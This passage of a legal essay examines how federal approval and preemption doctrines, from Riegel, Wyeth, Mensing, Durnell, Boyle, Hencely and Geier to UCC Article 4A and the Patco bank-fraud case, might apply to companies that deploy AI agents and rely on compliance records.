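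AI also complicates the duty not to deviate, because makers expect to keep updating their software. Since 2022, federal law has let them submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For an approved device, an update outside the plan could depart from the approval and support a parallel claim. A reliable record of each update and its test results would then matter to both sides, as factory records would in a case about a catheter.

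An agent built on a large language model has had even less outside review. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no generative AI device that the FDA had authorized, and in August the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should regulate such devices. Software that only handles a hospital's administration is not a medical device, so the device clause does not protect the maker of a scheduling agent that delays an urgent appointment.

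### Hospitals as deployers

A hospital that uses an AI device is its deployer, and the approval the maker obtained does little to protect the hospital from liability. The preemption clause limits what state law can require of the device, but patients can still sue over how doctors and nurses used it. The Supreme Court explained in 2001 that the FDA regulates the sale of devices without interfering in the practice of medicine. For example, approval of a catheter would not excuse a doctor who carelessly inflated it beyond the limit on its label.

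The maker's warnings can shift responsibility toward doctors too. *AI in Radiology* describes the *learned intermediary doctrine*, under which a device maker satisfies its duty to warn by informing the physician, who must then understand the risks and explain them to the patient. A hospital whose radiologists ignore a warning about a scanner's AI software cannot expect the maker to be held liable for the resulting harm.

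A hospital could answer an allegation of misuse with a compliance record showing that its staff used the software on the right kind of patient, followed the settings on the label, and had a doctor review the output. The record would help less if the hospital had kept using the software after its own doctors reported missed tumors, because the FDA never decided whether a hospital with those reports should continue. If the software is one of the few AI products with premarket approval, the patient may have no claim against the maker, which gives the patient's lawyer more reason to look closely at the hospital.

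## Drug and pesticide labels approved by a federal agency

The clause that protected Medtronic's catheter covers only medical devices. Congress wrote no such clause for prescription drugs, and *Preemption and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FD&C Act)* (Shen and Kafka, 2026) notes that state law is most likely to survive where Congress is silent. To end a claim over its label, a drug maker therefore has to show that state tort law conflicts with federal law, usually because the company could not obey both. Its chances depend on how much freedom federal law gave it to change the label.

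### Two patients

In April 2000, Diana Levine, a professional musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine and nausea. A physician assistant gave her Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan by "IV push", injecting it straight into her arm. The drug got into an artery, where it causes gangrene, and doctors had to amputate her right hand and then her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but contained no instruction to use a drip, which is much safer. A jury found Wyeth liable and put Levine's damages at $7.4 million.

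In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court voted six to three to reject Wyeth's argument that it could not have changed an approved label. An FDA rule lets the maker of a brand-name drug strengthen a warning as soon as it applies for the change. Wyeth had grounds to use the rule, since at least 20 earlier Phenergan injections had led to gangrene and an amputation. The FDA could have rejected the new warning afterward, but Wyeth had no "clear evidence" that the agency would have done so. The trial judge had found that neither the company nor the agency gave more than passing attention to the choice between an IV push and an IV drip.

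Gladys Mensing's doctor prescribed the stomach drug Reglan in 2001, and her pharmacist gave her the generic version, metoclopramide. After taking it for several years, she developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe disorder that causes involuntary movements. She sued the generic's makers for failing to warn her adequately about long-term use.

The Supreme Court rejected her claim by five votes to four in *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011). Federal law required the generic's label to match the brand-name label, so its makers could not strengthen the warning before the FDA approved the change. They could have asked the FDA for help, and the agency might then have persuaded the brand-name maker to change both labels. The Court held that this possibility was not enough to save her claim, because a company that needs the government's "special permission and assistance" can't meet its duty under state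 law on its own.

The Court conceded that the difference would make little sense to Mensing, who could have sued if her pharmacist had given her the brand-name drug. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, objected that the generic makers had never asked the FDA for a stronger warning and so had not shown that they couldn't get one.

### The freedom to do more

Together, the two decisions give a test for a defendant that relies on an agency's approval but has no preemption clause to protect it:

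1. Identify the precaution that state tort law would have required.
2. Ask whether federal law allowed the defendant to take that precaution without first getting permission. If it did not, the claim fails, as Mensing's did.
3. If it did, ask whether the agency would have blocked the precaution. The claim fails only if the defendant has clear evidence that it would have. Wyeth had none, so Levine won.

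The Court explained what counts as clear evidence in *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019). More than 500 people had sued Merck over unusual thighbone fractures, which they blamed on its osteoporosis drug Fosamax. Merck had asked the FDA in 2008 to let it add a warning, and the agency refused in 2009. Merck argued that this refusal proved the FDA would have rejected any warning about these fractures. The patients replied that the agency had objected only to Merck's wording, which referred to "stress fractures", a less serious injury.

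Under *Albrecht*, a drug maker must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve that warning. The refusal must come through an action with the force of law, such as the formal rejection of a proposed label. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the evidence meets this standard. The Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court to apply the standard.

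This refinement makes it harder for a company to rely on a guess about what its regulator would have done. The useful evidence is the company's correspondence with the agency, and a record of its ordinary operations can't replace it.

If a deployer's contract with the developer forbids it to change an agent's settings, that constrains the deployer less than federal law constrains a generic drug maker. The contract is a private agreement, and the deployer could have chosen a different agent or declined to use one for that job.

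### The Roundup verdict

John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. In 2019 he sued its manufacturer, Monsanto, in Missouri, partly for failing to put a cancer warning on the label. A jury awarded him $1.25 million on that claim, and a state appeals court upheld the verdict. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* on June 25, 2026.

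Unlike the drug cases, this one involved an express preemption clause. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) bars states from imposing "any requirements for labeling or packaging in addition to or different ..." the federal ones. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, had to identify the federal requirement and compare it with Durnell's claim.

He found the federal requirement in the way the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers pesticides. A company can't sell a pesticide until the EPA registers it. The company submits its formula, test results and proposed label. Before registering the product, the EPA must determine that the label includes every warning necessary to protect health and contains nothing false or misleading. The company must then use that label or risk civil and criminal penalties. It may make minor changes by notifying the agency,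 but on the majority's reading it needs approval to add a warning about a hazard such as cancer.

The EPA first registered pesticides based on Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, in 1974, and approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning. It concluded in 1991 that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in humans, and repeated this in 1993. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen. The EPA looked at the question again and kept to its position in 2017, 2019 and 2020, and regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union also disagreed with the cancer agency. (A federal appeals court vacated the EPA's 2020 decision in 2022, which the majority mentions only in a citation.)

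Federal law thus prohibited Monsanto from selling Roundup with a cancer warning until the EPA approved or ordered one. Both sides agreed that a duty under state tort law can be a labeling requirement. A verdict that Monsanto should have added the warning therefore imposed a requirement "in addition to" the federal label, and the clause barred it.

Kavanaugh called *Riegel*, the catheter case, "dispositive" because the device clause is nearly identical to the pesticide clause and the two approval systems work in much the same way. He reasoned that if the FDA's approval of a device creates federal requirements, so does the EPA's approval of a pesticide label.

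The majority repeatedly noted that Monsanto could not have added a cancer warning on its own, and suggested that the law does not ordinarily punish people retroactively for doing what the government required. But the majority added in a footnote that even if Monsanto had been free to add the warning, a state duty to do so would still exceed the federal requirements, as it would for an approved device. Levine's case depended on the drug maker's freedom to strengthen its label, so she would probably have lost if the same statutory words had applied to prescription drugs.

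Durnell also worried about dangers that emerge after registration. The majority replied that companies must report new evidence of harm, that the EPA reviews each registration every 15 years and can demand a new label at any time, and that anyone may petition the agency and challenge its answer in court. These processes could protect future users, but none would compensate someone already ill.

### The peanut farmers' case

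The Court had interpreted the same clause once before, in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences LLC* (2005). Texas peanut farmers said that Dow's weedkiller Strongarm had stunted their crops in alkaline soil, although the label recommended it wherever peanuts are grown. The Court held that the clause allows a state labeling duty that is equivalent to a federal one. It sent the farmers' warning claim back so that lower courts could compare Texas law with FIFRA's ban on *misbranded* pesticides, those whose labels are misleading or lack a necessary warning.

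*Bates* also gave an example of a claim that would fail. If an EPA regulation requires the word "CAUTION" on a pesticide, a plaintiff can't sue on the theory that the label should have said "DANGER". In *Durnell*, Kavanaugh treated the EPA's decision about Roundup's label like that regulation, because both give specific content to the general ban on misbranding. A plaintiff therefore can't avoid preemption by observing that state and federal law both demand "adequate" warnings, a comparison he thought was far too general.

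He distinguished the farmers' claim because it concerned whether Strongarm worked, which the EPA had not reviewed when it registered the product. Durnell's claim concerned safety, which the EPA does review. This distinction is sensible and matches the second of the five questions, whether the approving body examined the risk that came about. But as the dissent in *Durnell* pointed out, the distinction played a much smaller role in *Bates*.

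### Registration and the finding behind it

Durnell's best argument relied on another part of FIFRA, which makes registration *prima facie* evidence that a pesticide and its label comply with the registration rules. Registration therefore proves compliance unless someone produces enough evidence to the contrary. But it is never "a defense for the commission of any offense" under the Act, and selling a misbranded pesticide is an offense. Durnell argued that if registration can't defeat a federal misbranding charge, it can't defeat a state claim that enforces the same duty.

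The majority answered that the provision mentions only offenses under the Act, so it limits what a company can argue against the EPA, not against an injured customer. The majority also noted that the provision dates from 1947, when the government could not refuse to register a pesticide and registration did not indicate compliance.

The majority also explained that Monsanto was relying on the EPA's specific determination that glyphosate labels did not need a cancer warning, and was not invoking "the mere fact of 'registration'" as a complete defense. This answer matters more for anyone who hopes to rely on a certificate.

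A general certificate of compliance, like registration alone, can show that a product passed through a process, but not that anyone considered the precaution the injured person says was missing. If the property manager's agent had a certificate of compliance with a national AI safety standard, a court would learn little from it about whether the agent should have checked for frail tenants before turning off the heat. The firm would have a much better argument if a federal agency had studied that question, decided that agents need not check, and ordered firms to use the procedure it had approved.

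A signed record does not close this gap. *Durnell* depended on what the EPA had decided about cancer and on the legal force of that decision, and nobody doubted which label was on the bottle.

The reach of this distinction is uncertain because it was only one of several independent answers. Elsewhere the majority reasoned more broadly that registering a pesticide expresses the EPA's judgment that the label contains all necessary safety warnings. On that reasoning, Monsanto might be immune even from a claim about a danger the EPA had never studied. The Court did not have to choose between the broader reasoning and the narrower distinction, because the EPA had examined glyphosate and cancer many times. The narrower distinction is easier to justify because it gives weight to a decision the EPA actually made.

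### Justice Jackson's dissent

Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, accepted that federal approval "should count for something", but she thought the majority had misidentified the federal requirement. FIFRA bans the sale of a pesticide without adequate warnings, and the ban still applies after registration. Missouri law also requires adequate warnings, so in her view Durnell's claim duplicated federal law instead of adding to it.

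Her argument relied on the provision about registration. *Bates* had defined a requirement as "a rule of law that must be obeyed". If registration is only prima facie evidence that a label complies, an approved label may still break the law, and Jackson thought it made no sense to call such a label a legal requirement. She argued that the majority's theory would turn rebuttable evidence into conclusive proof. She would have given preemptive force to EPA regulations that prescribe particular words, such as "CAUTION" or "DANGER", but not to decisions about individual products. She read the EPA's hazard-warning regulations as covering only acute dangers such as poisoning and leaving cancer warnings to the general ban.

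She gave an example that also involved Roundup. In 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup product's label that did not warn that the product might leak. The agency soon found that the product could leak or spray onto people who followed the directions, and it fined Monsanto for selling a misbranded pesticide. The majority called it "highly doubtful" that the EPA would bring such a case over an approved label, and the government's lawyer told the Court that the agency does not bring such cases. The majority never mentions the leak case, but it argues that one such enforcement action would not change the result.

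Jackson also challenged the claim that Monsanto had no choice. She found that the EPA had let companies add state-specific cancer warnings without prior approval at least six times, and that one of those companies was a subsidiary of Bayer, which owns Monsanto. If Monsanto did need approval, it could have applied to amend its label, which she considered far simpler than the chain of requests facing the generic drug makers in Mensing. It could also have stopped selling Roundup.

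She argued that if an approved label settled the matter, the Court would have had no reason to send the farmers' warning claim back in 2005. The justices had also vacated a ruling against a plaintiff with a safety claim and told the lower court to reconsider the case in light of *Bates*. In her view, *Riegel* was different because the device statute has nothing like the provision on registration. She added that lawsuits encourage companies to look for new dangers and update their labels, and that almost every court to consider Monsanto's argument had rejected it.

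Jackson explains *Bates* better than the majority does, and the leak case is hard to reconcile with the majority's description of how the EPA behaves. Her reading is weaker on uniformity, which Congress chose as the title of the clause. If federal law required only an "adequate" warning, juries in different states could reach conflicting verdicts about glyphosate and cancer over a label that the EPA had approved many times. She would require uniformity only where regulations prescribe specific words, which would give companies little protection against claims over long-term risks.

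Justice Thomas joined the majority but doubted whether an agency's action can displace state law at all. The Supremacy Clause refers to the Constitution, federal laws and treaties, and an agency's decision is none of these. He accepted, however, that state law should probably not force companies to contradict a federal command. No other justice joined his opinion.

### Rulings since June 2026

The Court's reasoning could affect many other products. In *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, Hjelmaas expects similar results wherever a statute combines this kind of approval with a similar clause. The majority cited comparable clauses for cosmetics, nonprescription drugs, meat, poultry, eggs and some food labels.

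A court cited the decision the same day in *Brower*, a toothpaste case. According to the law firm Dechert, the court held that federal law barred claims that the label should have disclosed heavy metals, because the FDA's detailed rules for toothpaste did not require this. The court allowed claims about slogans such as "Responsibly Made" to proceed because the manufacturer had chosen to put the slogans on the label.

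The federal appeals court in New York made a similar distinction on July 30 in *Yousefzadeh v. Johnson & Johnson Consumer Inc* (2026). About 100 lawsuits had followed an FDA advisory panel's finding that the decongestant phenylephrine, taken by mouth, works no better than a placebo. As Jonathan Stempel reports, the court held that federal law preempted most of the consumers' claims because the companies had followed the FDA's labeling rules. It revived claims over the words "maximum strength", which companies had added on their own. According to the opinion on FindLaw, it also revived claims over brand-name versions that the FDA had approved individually as new drugs.

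Both rulings distinguish what a regulator prescribed from what a company volunteered. A deployer that advertises "a person approves every external email" has volunteered a promise. If the promise proved false, federal approval of another part of its system would probably not protect the deployer.

The same appeals court had ruled for the plaintiffs on July 13 in a case about nonprescription drugs, which must carry a general pregnancy warning. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* reports the holding that the FDA's rule does not stop manufacturers from adding warnings. The Chamber, a business lobby, had argued that federal law did not permit extra warnings that varied from state to state. The ruling is closer to *Wyeth* than to *Durnell*. The preemption clause for nonprescription drugs exempts state product liability law, so injured patients can still argue that a company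 was free to add warnings.

*Durnell* has had its most direct effect on other Roundup cases. Law360's *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell* reports that in October the Supreme Court sent back the case of a California man with the same cancer who had won $28 million. Lower courts will have to decide how much of the award, if any, stands.

Plaintiffs have turned to claims that don't depend on the label. In St. Louis, three women argued that Roundup's design made it too dangerous to sell at all. Their lawyer accused Monsanto of ghostwriting scientific papers and engineering "a dubious EPA approval", according to Law360's *Monsanto Starts First Roundup Trial Since High Court Ruling*. Bayer pointed to the EPA's safety assessments, and on October 29 the jury unanimously found for the company. The same findings had barred Durnell's claim outright, but here they were only evidence.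 It is unclear how much they influenced the jury, since Bayer had reported favorable outcomes in 17 of its previous 25 trials, according to Claims Journal's *Bayer Wins Roundup Trial as Settlement Decision Looms* (2026). A judge has yet to decide whether to approve a $7.25 billion settlement of most of the remaining claims.

Some defense lawyers think design claims should not reach a jury either. Reed Smith's *Supreme Court Roundup Decision* (2026) argues that *Riegel* barred claims over a catheter's design as well as its label, so *Durnell* should do the same for pesticides. The device clause covers any state requirement that relates to safety or effectiveness, but FIFRA's covers only requirements for "labeling or packaging". *Bates* held that a duty to design a reasonably safe product is not a labeling or packaging requirement, and *Durnell* does not overrule that holding. The majority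 even noted that a state may ban a registered pesticide.

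## Military contractors and car makers who followed a government choice

Monsanto won *Durnell* because of a clause in the pesticide statute. No statute gave similar protection to makers of military equipment, so the Supreme Court created a defense for them. That defense is the closest American rule to "we followed the approved procedure".

### The escape hatch

On April 27, 1983, a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father sued Sikorsky, the division of United Technologies that had built the helicopter. The escape hatch opened outward, so the pressure made it useless under water, and other equipment obstructed the handle. The jury, which also heard a claim about a faulty repair, awarded $725,000.

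In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that federal law can bar a claim over a design like this. Justice Scalia started from the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence but not for their policy judgments, known as discretionary functions. Choosing a design for military equipment is such a judgment, because it may mean trading some safety for combat effectiveness. If the government had built the helicopter itself, nobody could have sued it over that choice. Scalia thought it made little sense to allow the same lawsuit against a contractor, which would raise its prices to cover the risk.

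Selling to the government is not enough to earn this protection. Scalia compared three purchases:

- The government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not how to build it. The manufacturer can fulfill the contract and still add a safety feature that state law requires, so an injured person can sue.
- An official orders stock helicopters by model number, and their hatches happen to open outward. The manufacturer delivered exactly what the official ordered, but the government has no significant interest in that feature, so an injured person can sue here too.
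- The government orders helicopters built to specifications that show an outward-opening hatch. The contract now requires what state law would forbid, and the claim may fail.

The Court then set three conditions for the defense:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

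The first two conditions are meant to ensure that a government officer, and not just the contractor, considered the feature that caused the harm. If the specifications were vague, or the contractor departed from them, the dangerous feature was the contractor's own choice. The third protects the quality of the government's decision. Without it, a contractor that knew of a danger would have a reason to keep quiet, since a warning might lose it the contract and silence would not expose it to liability.

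A contractor that meets all three conditions has a defense even against people who never dealt with the government. Scalia's example was a civilian who sues the maker of a fighter jet over the noise of its engines.

The family had proposed a stricter rule, under which a contractor that played more than a minimal part in the design would have had to warn the government of the risks and tell it about any safer alternatives the contractor reasonably knew of. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Court rejected the rule because officials may make a real policy judgment about a design that someone else drew up, and because the rule would discourage contractors from helping with designs.

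Justice Brennan objected in dissent that the approval might be no more than "a rubber stamp" from an official who had not noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. He also noted that the defense protects a contractor that carelessly missed an obvious defect, since it knew of no danger to report. Both objections are strong. An official's signature on a detailed drawing proves that the official could have considered the hatch, but the Court's reasoning requires that the official actually did so.

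Sikorsky did not win outright, because the justices sent the case back. A jury must decide whether a contractor has met the conditions, and the justices could not tell whether the appeals court had made that decision itself.

### A contractor accused of breaking its instructions

Lower courts later extended *Boyle* well beyond equipment. Some held that federal law barred almost any claim against a contractor working alongside the military in a war zone, even if the contractor had disobeyed the military's orders. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* on April 22, 2026, by six votes to three.

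Fluor provided services at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Its contract required it to hire Afghans wherever possible. A subcontractor hired Ahmad Nayeb, whom the military had cleared despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. Base policy required Fluor to escort workers like Nayeb everywhere except at their work sites and to keep them in constant view. On Veterans Day in 2016, Nayeb put on a suicide vest and walked toward the start of a five-kilometer race. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, Nayeb set off the bomb, killing five people and leaving Hencely permanently disabled.

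The Army's investigation found Fluor primarily responsible. Fluor had let Nayeb check out tools he did not need for his job, and he used them to build the bomb on the base. Instead of escorting him to the exit at the end of his shifts, Fluor relied on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee. On the day of the attack, nobody noticed for nearly an hour that he was missing.

Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do "the very thing" that the lawsuit challenges. The military had required Fluor to employ Afghans but, by Hencely's account, had not required it to leave Nayeb unsupervised or give him tools. Thomas compared Fluor's contract to the air conditioner contract because Fluor could have obeyed both the military and state law.

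The decision leaves the three conditions in place but stops courts from using *Boyle* to protect conduct that the government never ordered or authorized. *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as replacing a categorical rule with an inquiry into the contractor's particular conduct. To win the case, Hencely must still prove that Fluor was negligent.

Justice Alito's dissent focused on what would happen at trial. Fluor planned to blame the military for clearing Nayeb, a former Taliban member, and a jury might then have to judge a wartime policy that accepted some danger in return for Afghan support. Commanders might have to testify, and the government might have to disclose sensitive documents. Because the military is immune, Fluor could also end up paying for harm that was partly the military's fault. These concerns are serious when the claim is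 about letting Nayeb onto the base, but much weaker for the claims about tools and escorts, where the Army found that Fluor failed to carry out what the military had decided.

*Hencely* makes proof of conformity more valuable. Fluor could have answered most of the Army's criticisms with a reliable record that staff had kept Nayeb in view and issued only the tools he needed. But the record has to show that staff did what the instruction required. The policy called for an escort, so a perfect log of who signed out at the end of a shift would not have helped Fluor much.

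### Airbags and seat belts

Car makers rarely build to a government design, but federal safety standards sometimes let them choose between devices. A maker that picks a permitted option may argue that a jury cannot penalize it for the choice.

Alexis Geier was seriously injured in 1992 when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and she sued Honda for leaving one out. For cars made from September 1986, a federal standard required only 10 percent of each maker's fleet to have *passive restraints*, which protect people without their having to do anything. Makers could use airbags, automatic belts or another device. The required share rose in stages to 100 percent for cars made after September 1, 1989.

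The statute at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company, Inc* (2000) provided that a maker who met a federal standard could still face "liability under common law", which seemed to favor Geier. Justice Breyer read this savings clause as ruling out an automatic compliance defense while leaving the ordinary rules of conflict preemption in place. A savings clause therefore does not protect a claim that would obstruct a federal goal.

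The Department of Transportation did have such a goal. In 1984, it wanted makers to introduce a mix of safety devices gradually, so that it could compare them and makers could improve them. In the 1970s, many makers had met an earlier version of the standard with a device that stopped a car from starting until its occupants buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress barred the department from requiring it. In 1984, the department estimated that only 12.5 percent of people in front seats buckled their manual belts. Airbags would help, but they would add about $320 to the price of a car, might cost $800 to replace, and could endanger children sitting out of position. The department rejected an all-airbag rule because it feared another public backlash.

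A tort duty to install airbags would have applied to every similar car at once and undone both the mix and the gradual schedule. The Court voted five to four to bar Geier's claim. Justice Stevens, dissenting, accused the majority of "unprecedented use of inferences from regulatory history and commentary", according to the New York Times. Geier's lawyers at Trial Lawyers for Public Justice had found passages in that history that supported Geier's claim. The department had called an airbag with a lap and shoulder belt the most effective system, and had expected "potential liability for any deficient systems" to push makers toward better ones.

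Honda had been free to install an airbag, just as the drug maker in *Wyeth* had been free to strengthen its label. The drug maker's freedom allowed the patient's claim to proceed, but in *Geier* the department had a safety reason for letting car makers choose.

*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) involved a later version of the same standard. Thanh Williamson died in a 2002 crash while sitting in a Mazda minivan's rear aisle seat, which had only a lap belt. Two relatives who wore lap-and-shoulder belts survived, the Wisconsin Law Journal (2011) reports. The standard let makers install either kind of belt in that seat, and the California courts had followed *Geier* and dismissed the family's claim.

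All eight justices who took part voted to revive the suit, and Breyer again wrote the main opinion. The department believed that lap-and-shoulder belts were safer, did not expect the public to resist them and did not seek a mix of belt types. It declined to require them mainly because of the cost. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* explains that a judgment about cost could not by itself bar the claim, because the statute authorized only minimum standards and costs change over time. The government had supported preemption in *Geier* but opposed it here. *Court says Mazda can be sued over seat-belt death* notes that in 2007, four years before the decision, the department changed the rule to require lap-and-shoulder belts in every seat.

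Sotomayor (2011), concurring in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc*, warned courts not to read *Geier* as barring a claim whenever a regulation gives car makers a choice. She wrote that a claim is barred only if there are strong indications that the agency needed makers to have that choice to achieve a significant goal.

Suppose a federal rule let building managers' AI agents warn tenants of a heating shutoff by either phoning each one or posting a notice in the lobby. A tenant who never saw the notice sues, arguing that the manager should have phoned. If the agency allowed both methods because it wanted to compare them and feared that constant calls would make tenants ignore real emergencies, the manager could rely on *Geier*. If the agency thought calls were safer but too expensive to require, the case would look like *Williamson*. A signed record that the agent posted the notice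 would be the same in both situations, so the manager's lawyer would also need the agency's explanation of its rule.

### Who approved the agent's procedure

The *Boyle* defense exists to protect a public decision, and a deployer writing its own procedure involves no such decision. The deployer can meet only one of the defense's conditions, by showing that its agent conformed to the procedure, if its record is complete. It can't meet the others because no government officer approved the specifications and there was no officer to warn about dangers.

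A private customer's procedure gives a deployer little more protection. Suppose the owner of the apartment building wrote the heating policy and the management firm's agent followed it exactly. The owner may have heard about every known danger, but has no immunity for the firm to share, and the tenant never agreed to the policy. The owner's instructions might help show that the firm acted reasonably, or help it recover some of the damages from the owner, but they would not end the tenant's claim.

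A federal agency's approval could satisfy all three conditions, even if the deployer drafted the procedure, as long as officials considered the feature that caused the harm. The heating policy would probably fail this test. It did not mention frail tenants, so an agency that approved it would not have decided whether the firm should check for them. The firm could have followed the policy and checked anyway, just as the air conditioner's manufacturer could have added a safety feature.

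Many procedures for AI agents will have the same weakness. Companies use agents to handle situations that nobody specified in advance, but the more an instruction leaves to the agent's judgment, the harder it is to attribute a particular action to the official who approved the instruction. The defense best fits instructions that set fixed limits, such as a maximum length for a shutoff.

Even then, *Boyle* might not apply, because it concerned equipment, and a firm that runs an agent for a federal agency usually sells a service. *Hencely* points service contractors to an older case, *Yearsley* (1940), in which a contractor built dikes on the Missouri River for the government and the work washed away part of a landowner's property. The contractor was not liable, because it had done what the government validly authorized. A deployer with approval from a city or state agency could use neither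 defense, because both protect the federal government's work. It would need a similar rule in state law.

### Dangers that only the deployer knows about

The supplier must warn the government only about dangers that the supplier knows of and the government does not. The military flies its own helicopters, so it can discover some of their faults itself. But an agency that reviews an AI agent's written procedure may never see the agent at work, while the deployer has the test results, complaints and logs of past failures.

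Suppose a deployer expects to earn $1 million from a contract and thinks it has a 20 percent chance of losing the contract if it discloses a known fault. Disclosure has an expected cost of $200,000. If approval protected the deployer whatever it had disclosed, staying silent would cost it nothing. If the deployer loses the defense by staying silent, and there is a 5 percent chance that the fault will lead to a $10 million judgment, silence has an expected cost of $500,000 and the deployer does better to disclose. Without the duty to disclose, the approvals most likely to protect a deployer would include those it obtained by leaving out the most important facts.

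The *Boyle* condition covers only dangers that the supplier actually knew about. If it applied to AI, a deployer that never tested its agent would have little to disclose and would keep its defense. Scalia worried that a broader duty would put contractors at risk unless they found every defect. A legislature that wanted a similar defense for AI could meet that concern by requiring deployers to do reasonable testing and disclose the results, without requiring them to find every defect.

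Disclosure would also have to continue after approval. Unlike a hatch, which stays as the factory built it, an agent keeps meeting new situations, so its deployer may learn of a danger months after an official approved the procedure. Pesticide makers already have to report new evidence of harm to the EPA. A deployer with good records would find it hard to claim it didn't know of a danger, because the log it offered to prove compliance might also show, for example, that three earlier shutoffs had each ended with a call for an ambulance.

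## Bank transfers: how an agreed security procedure shifts the loss

A business and its bank agree on the passwords and checks that the business uses to send money from its account, and no public official approves them. American law still lets a bank that followed the agreed procedure leave a loss with its customer. This is therefore the existing rule closest to what a deployer with a compliance record would want.

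The rule is in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial statute that the states enact with small changes. The article dates from 1989, when banks and businesses were moving more than $1 trillion a day electronically and no comprehensive body of law governed the transfers. One problem it addresses is theft. Someone who steals a company's password can order its bank to send money abroad, and the thief is usually out of reach by the time anyone notices, so either the bank or the customer has to bear the loss.

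### The test for shifting the loss

By default, the bank bears the loss when it pays an order the customer did not authorize, and it must refund the money with interest. It can avoid this by proving that the customer authorized the order or is bound by it under agency law. This defense seldom helps, because the bank sees only a message on a screen and can't tell who sent it.

The bank's better option is to rely on a security procedure. Under Minnesota Statutes' *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, which contains the current wording of section 4A-202, an order counts as the customer's "whether or not authorized" if it meets four conditions:

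- The bank and the customer agreed to use a security procedure to verify orders.
- The procedure was a commercially reasonable way to guard against unauthorized orders.
- The bank accepted the order in good faith.
- The bank met its obligations under the procedure and obeyed any recorded instruction from the customer about which orders to accept.

A reliable log of the transaction mainly helps with the last condition.

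A judge decides whether the procedure was commercially reasonable. The judge considers what the customer told the bank it wanted, which alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers generally use. The judge also considers what the bank knew about the customer, including the size, type and frequency of its usual payments. Under the official comments, the procedure need not be the best available, only reasonable for that customer and that bank. If a customer refuses a reasonable procedure, chooses another and agrees in a record to be bound by orders that pass it, the chosen procedure also counts as reasonable.

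A customer can still recover its money under section 4A-203 of the New York Uniform Commercial Code, *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, if it proves that the order did not come, directly or indirectly, from anyone it had entrusted with payments, or from anyone who got access or information from a source it controlled. The customer's fault is irrelevant. The customer can use this exception if a thief broke into the bank's own system, but not if the thief took the password from an infected computer in the customer's office, even if everyone there was careful.

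The parties can't change most of these rules by contract, although a bank may agree in writing to give up some of its protection. Since June 3, 2026, New York's version has required the bank to prove that it complied with "the bank's obligations" under the procedure (New York Uniform Commercial Code, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, 2025), so a customer's lapse, such as sharing a password, should not count as a failure by the bank.

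### Six payments from Patco's account

Patco Construction, a small developer in Sanford, Maine, used Ocean Bank's online service mainly for its weekly payroll. It paid on Fridays, from computers in its office, and its largest payroll payment was $36,634.74. In May 2009, thieves made six payments from the account in about a week, totaling $588,851.26. The bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83, and Patco lost the remaining $345,444.43.

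The thieves had an employee's ID and password and the answers to her "challenge questions", personal questions the bank used as an extra check. The bank's software gave every transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000 and asked these questions when the score exceeded 750 or the payment exceeded a dollar threshold. The bank set that threshold at $100,000 in August 2007 and lowered it to $1 in June 2008, a change it later defended as a way to catch small frauds.

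The change made the questions much less useful. At the old threshold, Patco would rarely have had to answer them, because its payments were small and its risk scores usually ran from 10 to 214. At $1, its employees typed the answers for every payment, which gave a keylogger, malware that records typing, a chance to capture them at least once a week. The first theft, for $56,594, had a risk score of 790, and the software asked the same questions it would have asked for a payroll payment.

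Nobody at the bank was monitoring the scores, and nobody called Patco. The company found out six days after the thefts began, when one of its owners received a mailed notice that some transfers had bounced because the account numbers were invalid.

In *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, held that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable. The judges emphasized that they relied on the bank's failures taken together. The bank had increased the risk of fraud by lowering the threshold, had applied the same threshold to every customer, and had ignored its own warnings. It had also seen at least two earlier frauds in which the thieves answered the questions correctly. Patco's expert testified that all her other clients with the same software had added a safeguard, such as having staff review suspicious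 payments.

The law firm Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012) points out that the bank lost even though its authentication technology fully complied with federal regulators' guidance. That guidance also told banks to adjust their security as threats changed. Buying an approved system was therefore not enough when the bank's settings had disabled the system's most useful feature.

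A signed compliance record would have helped Patco more than the bank. It would have shown that someone entered the right ID, password and answers for the stolen payments, but it would also have preserved the risk score of 790 that nobody acted on.

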